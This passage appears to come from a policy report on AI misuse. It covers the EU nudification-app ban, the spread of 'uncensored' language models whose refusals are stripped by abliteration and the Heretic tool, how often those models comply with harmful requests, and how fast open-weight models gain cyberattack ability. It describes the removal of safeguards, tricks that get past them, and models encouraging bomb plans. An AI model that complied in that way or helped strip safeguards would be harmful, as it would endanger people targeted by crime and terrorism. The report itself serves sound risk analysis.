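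A company can break the rule without intending to make a nudification app, because the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. An online service can keep these measures running. The publisher of an open-weight image editor can include them too, but a user who downloads the weights may be able to remove them, as happened with Stable Diffusion's filter. How much protection counts as reasonable in that case will matter a great deal to companies that publish weights.

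The ban's effect on hobbyists is less clear. An adapter is only part of an AI system, and its maker may be an anonymous person outside Europe with no turnover on which to base a fine. The AI Act's duties for users also generally exclude people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who makes pictures at home probably faces more legal risk from national criminal law. The ban will most likely affect companies first, including those that run image models for paying customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models they studied available through two such services.

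The EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent is too new for there to be any evidence of its effect. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

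## Uncensored language models

In late February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the files on 4chan, which gave hobbyists a much better language model to run and modify than any they'd had before. By May, some hobbyists were publishing chatbots that rarely refused a request. 10a Labs later counted 3,471 models with deliberately removed guardrails that people had uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

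Removing a language model's refusals took specialist skill until November 2025, when a free tool called Heretic made it a single step. The supply of uncensored models then jumped, but the number of applications built on them had already been rising for months, probably because the models had become easy to run. Uncensored models comply with most harmful requests and seem to lose little quality. There is still little evidence that people have done more harm with them than they could have with ordinary chatbots.

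### From the LLaMA leak to Heretic

The leaked LLaMA had no guardrails, because Meta had trained it only to continue text. Hobbyists turned it into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on conversations with ChatGPT, and it picked up ChatGPT's refusals. The first uncensored chatbots were fine-tuned on data without these refusals. Criminals could already use older models that never had guardrails. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, WormGPT, a criminal chatbot advertised on underground forums, reportedly ran on one of these models, GPT-J. The same study found 42 new uncensored models on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, though these figures include compressed copies and models that, like GPT-J, had no guardrails to remove.

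Companies soon began publishing chatbots that already refused harmful requests, so hobbyists who disliked the refusals had to remove them. This took skill but not much money. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes a team that stripped most of the guardrails from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. In 2024, academic research into how models refuse led to a cheaper method, which hobbyists turned into scripts. They call the resulting models "abliterated". Users of the scripts still had to understand how a language model works internally.

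Heretic, written by the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, made that knowledge unnecessary. WYSU quotes Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, as saying that removal used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. A laptop that cheap could presumably handle only a small model.

10a Labs distinguishes originals, whose makers removed the guardrails themselves, from copies that other people repackaged. It found no originals made with the tool Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's total. Hobbyists produced about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

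That comparison probably exaggerates Heretic's effect. The tool accounted for about 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month that people made in other ways or without saying how. That is well above the 22-month average of 89, probably because output was already growing before Heretic. By this calculation, the tool roughly doubled the supply rather than quadrupling it. The true effect could be larger, because a fifth of all originals don't show how they were made and some of those may also come from Heretic. It could also be smaller, because some Heretic users would otherwise have used the older scripts.

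Heretic seems to have brought in more people. The number of accounts that had published at least one original rose from about 640 to more than 1,055. About half of Heretic's users published more than one, compared with 25% to 31% of people who used fine-tuning. One account modified models from 72 different families in 79 days.

However, the thousandth uncensored model adds much less than the first. Most are altered versions of the same few families, mainly Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, and 41% have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough for many home computers. The number of models is therefore a poor guide to what their users can do, and a better guide to whose models hobbyists build on. Chinese models were the basis for 1% of new uncensored models in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed close to half. A rule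 that bound only American developers would still leave hobbyists with many models to modify.

### How one model becomes many copies

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything published by 15 prolific accounts, which gave 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were the 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 datasets for training models to misbehave.

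Each original has about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one popular producer's 192 originals have about 1,800, or more than nine each. Everyone else's originals average fewer than two.

Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. The largest made 36% and takes requests from the public, who have started about 3,000 discussions with it. Another has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including uncensored ones only incidentally. Removing guardrails is much less concentrated, since 61% of the producers who do it published only one original model. Only 24% of producers also repackage models, and 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and repackagers coordinate.

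Downloads are concentrated too. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, with 43.1 million downloads. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. The total is modest for Hugging Face, where one ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads.

10a Labs argues that the compressed copies make these models usable in practice. Sokhansanj's figures seem to contradict this, since compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. But Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to the account that 10a Labs lists as the largest repackager. If that account publishes mainly compressed copies, the two download figures can't both be right. Sokhansanj had to infer compression from names and labels, and counted models without such a label as uncompressed, so the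 10.1% is probably too low.

### Why applications grew before Heretic

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. About 30 new applications appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed, so the tool can't have started the acceleration.

The increase coincided with improvements to a free program that downloads a model and runs it on a home computer in one step. The program has its own catalogue of compressed models. Of the applications, 43% mention the program in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. 30% of the applications use the same family of uncensored models, and 10a Labs thinks this is mainly because the catalogue includes that family by default.

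This makes sense because an application developer needs just one uncensored model that works and that users can install without help. Suitable models already existed in 2024. Heretic added many more, but that did little for developers who already had one. There had been few easy ways to run the model files. Face-swapping spread in a similar way when FakeApp put working code behind a simple interface.

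Other changes may have contributed. Open-weight models improved a lot during 2025, and better AI coding systems made it easier to publish any kind of application. 10a Labs does not give a comparable count of ordinary applications built on local models, so it is hard to tell whether the uncensored ones grew unusually fast. The large share of applications that rely on one program is better evidence than the dates.

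Few of these applications seem to have a large audience. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), or about seven each. However, 110 of them connect to Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model by messaging a bot, without installing anything.

### How many applications are malicious?

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious group includes tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware. It also includes applications for content that depends on the lack of guardrails, which could cover much sexual fiction. GPT-5 made these judgements in a single pass, and 10a Labs acknowledges that nobody compared them with human judgements.

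An unchecked classifier can greatly overstate the size of a small category. Suppose that 6% of applications are malicious and that the classifier is right 90% of the time on both malicious and harmless ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would correctly flag 54 of the 60 malicious ones and wrongly flag 94 of the 940 harmless ones. It would therefore flag about 15% of the applications as malicious, and nearly two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

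The 6% in this example comes from *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Two security specialists spent a week reading GitHub projects, found 229 applications that used uncensored models, and judged 14 of them malicious. All 14 were for erotic role-play or storytelling, not hacking. The study is older and found its applications differently, so the share may really have risen since. 10a Labs did find 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, but defenders also use tools that simulate attacks. The 25% could be several times too high, and a forecaster should not rely on it until somebody checks a sample by hand.

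### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests, including requests for criminal instructions and election disinformation. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. (10a Labs quotes an earlier draft's figure of 74.1% for the modified models.) GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's 99.7% of the time.

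The 80.0% compliance rate for modified models may not apply to all 8,608 repositories, because Sokhansanj chose large and recent models to represent the main families. One poorly guarded model, which complied with 39% of the requests, raised the unmodified models' average to 19.2%. The other four averaged about 14%. Some requests broke only Chinese or European rules, such as China's rules on social stability, and many unmodified models answered those. Modification increased compliance most for plainly harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, where it rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

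Two other tests found a similar pattern. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* tested 84 uncensored models on harmful requests. These models answered 69.3% of the requests overall and 89% of those for malware, while models with guardrails answered 23.1% overall. In 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism ran a pilot test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. Two models with their guardrails stripped out, included as a worst case, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are too few to establish an average, but the results show how completely a model can lose its guardrails.

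Guardrails also fail fairly often when nobody has removed them. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, compliance across all the models rose from 17% to 42% when a request with the same technical content gave research as its purpose instead of an intention to cause harm. Someone willing to lie can therefore get a lot of help without an uncensored model. With an uncensored model, that person doesn't need to invent an excuse, and no company can notice the conversation or close the account.

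A model that complies with every harmful request may still lack the skill to fulfil them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. After the researchers removed its guardrails, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In a separate test, it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic develops closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has some interest in publicising their dangers, but its compliance result is similar to Tech Against Terrorism's. How soon downloadable models catch up with the best closed ones matters at least as much as how easily people can remove guardrails.

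### What removal does to quality

Removing refusals means changing a model's weights, which could damage its other abilities. Sokhansanj found few obvious signs of damage. Among the modified models' answers, 0.6% were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, while the unmodified models produced no errors. The test did not measure accuracy, however, so it could not detect answers that were fluent but wrong.

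One enthusiast compared the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with that of an uncensored version downloaded about 216,000 times. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score fell from 84.4% to 83.8%, which may be noise. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose popular answers are false, it fell from 40.3% to 34.5%, so the uncensored version seems more likely to repeat common misconceptions. The test covered only one uncensored model, whose maker describes the removal of the censorship as crude, so more careful work might reduce accuracy less.

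This loss of accuracy hardly matters to someone writing a horror story, but it matters more to someone following instructions for a weapon, who may be unable to tell which steps are wrong. Removing refusals also appears to be less reliable on the largest models and often makes them worse. These weaknesses give some protection against unskilled users, but an uncensored copy of next year's model may still be more accurate than the original version of this year's.

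### Evidence of misuse

The clearest evidence of use comes from commercial websites. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 that ran on uncensored models. Erotic role-play was offered by 37 and help with hacking or malicious code by 10, and some sites offered more than one service. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users. Its users had published role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, and when the service began to remove these prompts, some users found ways around the rules. But 71% of the 52 sites also let customers choose closed models or models with guardrails.

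The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced members taught newcomers to set up their own models instead of paying for a criminal chatbot, much as members of MrDeepFakes helped beginners with face-swaps. The listings show that some criminals want these models and will help one another use them, but not that anyone went on to commit a crime. Thirty-two is also a small number for three forums, although members may trade advice in private too.

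The study's download figures are a poor measure of this demand. Its most downloaded model, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that many developers build on. The study's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in total, more than four times the total Sokhansanj found for models that people had probably modified on purpose.

Other evidence is anecdotal. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research bombing a building. On a cybercrime forum, a person who wanted an AI to make scam calls received a recommendation for Heretic. Nobody seems to have confirmed what either person did next. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counter-terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries more about the encouragement these models provide than the information. Some uncensored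 models respond to a plan to build a bomb in a cheerful tone, which might push an isolated person further towards violence.

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers all AI tools, and the published totals do not show how many cases involved an uncensored model. WYSU notes that people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots that have guardrails. A link to a death also does not establish that the AI provided uplift. The totals are a reason to take terrorist use of AI seriously, but they can't be used to estimate the harm from uncensored models.

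Such a list probably also misses cases involving uncensored models more often than cases involving closed ones. The provider of a closed chatbot may have a record of the conversation to give the police, while a model run at home leaves traces only on the user's machine. Known cases would therefore mostly involve closed chatbots even if attackers used both kinds equally. Attackers may also use uncensored models less, because those who can get answers from a free and more capable chatbot have less reason to install one. Nobody has good enough data to say which of these explanations matters more.

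### The argument over uncensored models

Most makers of uncensored models do not advertise them for crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* searched descriptions of uncensored models for keywords. About 44% promised uncensored content in general, 30% offered erotic role-play, and fewer than 4% mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Another 390 models covered medical advice or anatomy, where ordinary chatbots can be over-cautious. Makers may avoid announcing a criminal purpose, but the figures fit hobbyists' statements that they want fiction and fewer lectures.

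The main professional use of uncensored language models is security work. A defender may need a model to write an attack to test a company's systems, and a model with guardrails may refuse. *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (heise online, 2026) describes a start-up that makes money from models without refusals, and notes that these models help security teams but also create new risks of misuse.

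Weidmann objected on political grounds to letting a few companies decide what is acceptable. He also argued that a model is only a tool for processing and finding information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use models as they use other tools. He told Stokel-Walker that removing the guardrails "turns a model into an answering machine".

Comparing a model to a search engine understates what the model does, because it can also combine what other people have written, fit it to someone's plan, answer follow-up questions and offer encouragement. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure the difference by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could find online in a similar amount of time. It judged that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or weapons of mass destruction that went beyond the public material. But all but two of the models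 tested still had their guardrails. If the grading is right, ordinary models were already giving some dangerous help, which weakens both the claim that uncensored models are uniquely dangerous and the claim that they are harmless.

Another reply, from Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, concerns scale. He told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could strip a model's safeguards without help, but that offering already stripped models to everybody is a different matter. This argument was stronger before Heretic, when stripping a model took real skill. It now takes little work, at least for a small model. Already stripped copies probably still matter for casual users, since even a small obstacle seems to turn many of them away, as when Reddit banned its face-swap forum.

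A novelist who wants a murder scene doesn't need a model that will help with a real murder. A developer could in principle allow violent or sexual fiction and still refuse to help with a real attack, which would remove one common reason for downloading an uncensored model. This would not satisfy people who object to companies setting the limits at all, and security researchers would still need help with realistic attacks. Even Andrew Arditi, who co-wrote the 2024 research behind abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

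### What hubs remove and what survives

Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into computers, disrupt them or write malicious code. An uncensored model isn't necessarily designed for any of these, so whether the rules ban it depends largely on how its maker describes it. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for cyberattacks. In November Stokel-Walker found another uncensored version of GLM-5.3 from the same maker still on the site, although visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. Models from other makers that were openly advertised for attacks were also still there, including one whose creators said it had written working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

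A ban on models marketed for attacks may still do some good by making them harder for would-be attackers to find, but a maker can get around it by rewriting the description. As with likeness adapters, Hugging Face mostly waited for complaints. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that only 16.5% of the models in the study carried the hub's warning that they were not suitable for all audiences. In July 2026 the hub still had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In 2024 it had about 600 labelled "abliterated", according to WYSU.

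Sometime after March 2026, one of the three largest repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs does not explain why, but reports that copies of these models survive elsewhere. It concludes that removing a producer's models does little to reduce their availability. This is plausible, but 10a Labs infers it from the number of copies that existed, not from counts before and after a removal. It also does not report how many of the 936 models are still available in compressed form. Most of the likeness models that Civitai deleted did not quickly reappear, so a model does not necessarily stay available just because people had the chance to save it.

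Uncensored language models should be easier to replace than likeness adapters, because replacing an adapter requires somebody to collect pictures of the person and train it again. A hobbyist who loses an uncensored model can download the original from its developer and remove the guardrails again, which Heretic can do in minutes for some models. Deleting uncensored models therefore achieves less than deleting adapters while the original and the tool are both available. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic accessible in case hubs took uncensored models down.

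Other hubs also preserve copies without any effort by volunteers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 3,826 of the models it studied, or 33%, on at least one of five smaller hubs. Most were on two Chinese hubs, which copy models from Hugging Face to enlarge their own collections. After the researchers reported this to the hubs, two of the five promised to improve their services.

Casual users get these models from fewer places, which are easier to influence. If the program behind many of the applications dropped its most popular uncensored model family from its catalogue, people who already had the files could keep using them, but new users would need another source. Distribution also depends on the three busiest repackagers, although other people could take over their largely automated work. Hugging Face may become more cautious now that Nvidia has bought it, because Nvidia has many customers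 and government relationships to protect.

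## How soon dangerous capabilities reach open models and home computers

Removing a model's guardrails rarely makes it more capable, so what hobbyists can pass on depends on how capable the published models are. In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly 3 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. The largest don't fit on a home computer, but people can rent machines that run them. The latest estimate, from August 2025, is that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card lag by 6 to 12 months.

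A short lag matters most for computer attacks, because a capable model can do most of the work itself. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, and a trial with 153 beginners found no clear benefit from using mid-2025 models.

### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high on the same test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up K3's score on an index that rates old and new models on one scale, and found that a closed model had reached it 95 days earlier. That date, 23 April, is when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

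Hobbyists can't alter a model until they have its weights, so the right date to count from here is the day Moonshot released K3's weights. Counting from 16 July, when Moonshot began offering K3 through its own service, gives 84 days.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a company published a new model every 100 days, each 60 days behind on release, its lag would range from 60 to 160 days and average 110. An average over several months should therefore be longer than the lag on a release day, even for the same models.

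The figures for the other releases that Raschka mentions range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026, with no steady trend. Ergo was then the best American open-weight model, about three months behind the best Chinese one. By this measure, if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, hobbyists would, at least at first, lose only about three months of progress.

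### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged behind the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, measured on a general index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent leading closed model that was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of its data, and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably worse can still count as having caught up. Requiring a strictly higher score lengthens the lag to six months.

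A given lag in months between open-weight and closed models also means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The length of task that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models could. If the doubling took only three months, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

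The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far open-weight models trail closed ones at computer attacks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. When AISI had models attack a simulated company network on their own, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may get stuck when it can't plan for long enough, even if it has the hacking skill.

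AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But this method can only measure gaps that an open-weight model has already closed. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. No open-weight model had matched them by July, so these jumps could not yet lengthen the estimated lag. AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them.

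In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models, and found a lag of six to seven months. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the tests were different, so it does not show that the gap had widened again. A single model's lag can also differ greatly from one test to another. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting flaws. Developers' own scores deserve more caution than an outside tester's.

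The longest estimates of the lag come from benchmarks with secret questions. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The most likely reason is benchmark tuning, since developers can train a model on a public test or similar questions. The test's answers may also be in the training data. Both raise the model's score more than its general ability.

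Tuning may not explain the whole difference. People who run private tests often use independent hosts for Chinese models, to keep the questions away from the developers, and a host's copy may work slightly worse than the original. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Both would make the gap on private tests look longer than it is. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but that it would be "incredibly naive" to credit their results to that alone.

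| What the test measured | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, at release | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| General ability, average | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | Open-weight models, 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
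| Private benchmarks | Open-weight models, 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

All of these figures may be too short, because companies don't release every model they build. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because of unreleased models and weaker results on private tests. Anyone measuring how long a secret capability stays out of public hands should start counting when the company first has it. But a hospital or a software firm can use that time to prepare its defences only after someone tells it what is coming or gives it the model.

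Estimates also go out of date quickly. The best closed model in Epoch AI's May data scored about 159, while Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Lambert thinks the skills that benchmarks focus on also shift every 12 to 18 months. He expects open-weight models to struggle more as attention moves to fields like law and accounting, where training data are harder to get.

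### Kimi K3 and computer attacks

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. They published their joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July. K3 was the strongest open-weight model they had tested, but it was well behind the leading American models.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a website's code. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and about 76% for the leading American models. The most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The American models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and K3 for none.

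The other test was a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. This suggests that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company after someone had given it initial access. It does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected one, because the simulated network had no active defenders and its builders had deliberately left a way through.

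The testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They did not need to do so for K3, because its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Hosting problems limited the testers to a few tests of K3, so its overall rating is less certain than the others.

K3 was only three months behind on a general index, so a forecaster who applied that figure to hacking would probably have overestimated K3's ability. Five weeks after the joint assessment, the same forecaster might have underestimated GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held it back for two weeks of safety testing.

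### Copying a stronger model, or practising

One possible explanation for K3's uneven results is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This is cheaper than working out how to produce equally good answers from scratch.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the copied answers would contain little about hacking. The Decoder suggests that K3 could therefore have picked up Fable's general skills without its ability to attack. The timing limits how much this hypothesis can explain. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was public by about 9 June, only five weeks before K3's launch, so unless Moonshot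 obtained outputs earlier, they could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

Lambert thinks that people who focus on distillation overlook training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and gets automatic feedback. The leading American companies pay huge sums for new environments. Companies behind them, often in China, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. GLM-5.3 is a good example of what practice can do. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained it to find security flaws in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the simplest explanation for the model's results is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

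The difference matters for forecasting because a company that relies on distillation can't start copying until it can query the stronger model, while one that relies on practice can make progress without access to the closed model. With distillation, the lag depends partly on who gets access and what the filters block. Most developers probably do some of both, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

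### Too large for a home, but not for a rented machine

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to about 4 bits, each weight takes up around 0.54 bytes including overhead, so the compressed model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. It would take about 47 of these cards to hold the weights, and running the model would require more memory.

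Someone who can't buy such hardware can rent it by the hour, or pay a hosting company that already runs the model and charges by the amount of text it processes. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large Chinese open-weight model. The closed models in AISI's comparison cost about $85 per attempt. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI notes that actual costs may differ.

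A model's size therefore does little to stop people with small budgets from using it, but they have less privacy if they run it on a hosting company's computers. The company can in principle notice an attack and close the account. As with Google's ban on face-swap training, this works only if the host checks for misuse, and customers can move to another host.

Developers also publish smaller versions of their large models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights. At 0.54 bytes per weight, a compressed copy needs about 173 gigabytes of memory, more than five of the gaming cards can hold. A rich enthusiast or a small criminal group could afford enough cards, but an ordinary home computer has far less memory.

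### What fits on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated a separate lag for models that run on a single gaming card costing under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, or about 29.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes). Epoch AI set aside 6.6 gibibytes for the text the model is working on and 2 for other software, which leaves 21.2 for the weights. That is enough for about 42 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each, and Epoch AI set the limit at roughly 40 billion.

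LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, falls within that limit and scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions. The first closed model in Epoch AI's data to do as well was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% in December 2024, about seven months earlier. To estimate the average lag, Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best small models and another through the best models of any size, then measured how many months apart the lines were. The average was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three measures of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months when people voted on which answers they preferred.

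The lag for dangerous uses is probably longer than these figures suggest. Epoch AI notes that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Three of its four measures depend heavily on exam questions, and none tests whether a model can keep up an attack for hours. Longer work also needs more memory. If the model has to handle 20,000 tokens of text instead of 8,000, the memory set aside for text grows to about 15 gibibytes, which leaves room on the card for only about 25 billion weights. Many hobbyists have weaker machines that can run only smaller models.

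On the other hand, people who accept slower or worse answers can run somewhat larger models than Epoch AI assumed. Small models were also catching up in the preference votes, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models. Nobody seems to have repeated the calculation since August 2025, so the best available figure, 6 to 12 months, is not current.

Both lags start when a closed model gains the skill, so they should not be added together. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January and the pattern holds, a large downloadable model might have it by early summer, and a model that runs on a gaming card might have it by some time between July and the following January. The gaming-card estimate is much less certain for a skill that depends on long, independent work.

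### Firefox for $1,000

Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 these fixes and up to 48 hours to build an attack. The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files from anyone who opened a malicious webpage in one of these versions, even if that person clicked on nothing.

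Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preparation and early tests. A criminal could do without some of what the researchers built, such as a realistic offline copy of the target, but would probably still spend more than $1,000 on the first successful attack. Later attacks would be cheaper, and one skilled person could share the preparation with others, as hobbyists already share models and face-swap guides.

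The researchers spent about another $100,000 on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed against it. They caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. They used the model through online services, including Z.ai's own, and none refused or intervened. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

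A closed model had shown a similar ability earlier. Anthropic's *n days* reports that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. This success rate is not comparable to Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted individual fixes while Epoch AI needed only one way into each version. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected users, whereas anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### How much one more open model adds

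The marginal risk of publishing a model is the harm that people can do because of it, beyond what they could already do with everything else available. It covers everyone who might use the model, whereas uplift covers one person. Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on what is counted as already available.

GLM-5.3 added little to what the best closed models could do, since most tests found it weaker, but attackers could not freely use those closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on guarded versions of Anthropic's Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, so they have an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI's researchers also met no resistance from GLM-5.3.

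It is fairer to compare GLM-5.3 with the models that attackers could already download. One of these, K3, had failed to complete the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 Chrome flaws, whereas GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox. The tests differ, but this looks like a large increase in ability. The next model of equal ability will add much less to what attackers can do, as with the thousandth uncensored model, because they will already have a similar one. But if each developer considers only the marginal risk of publishing a model slightly better than the last one, every release can look harmless while the total change over a year is large.

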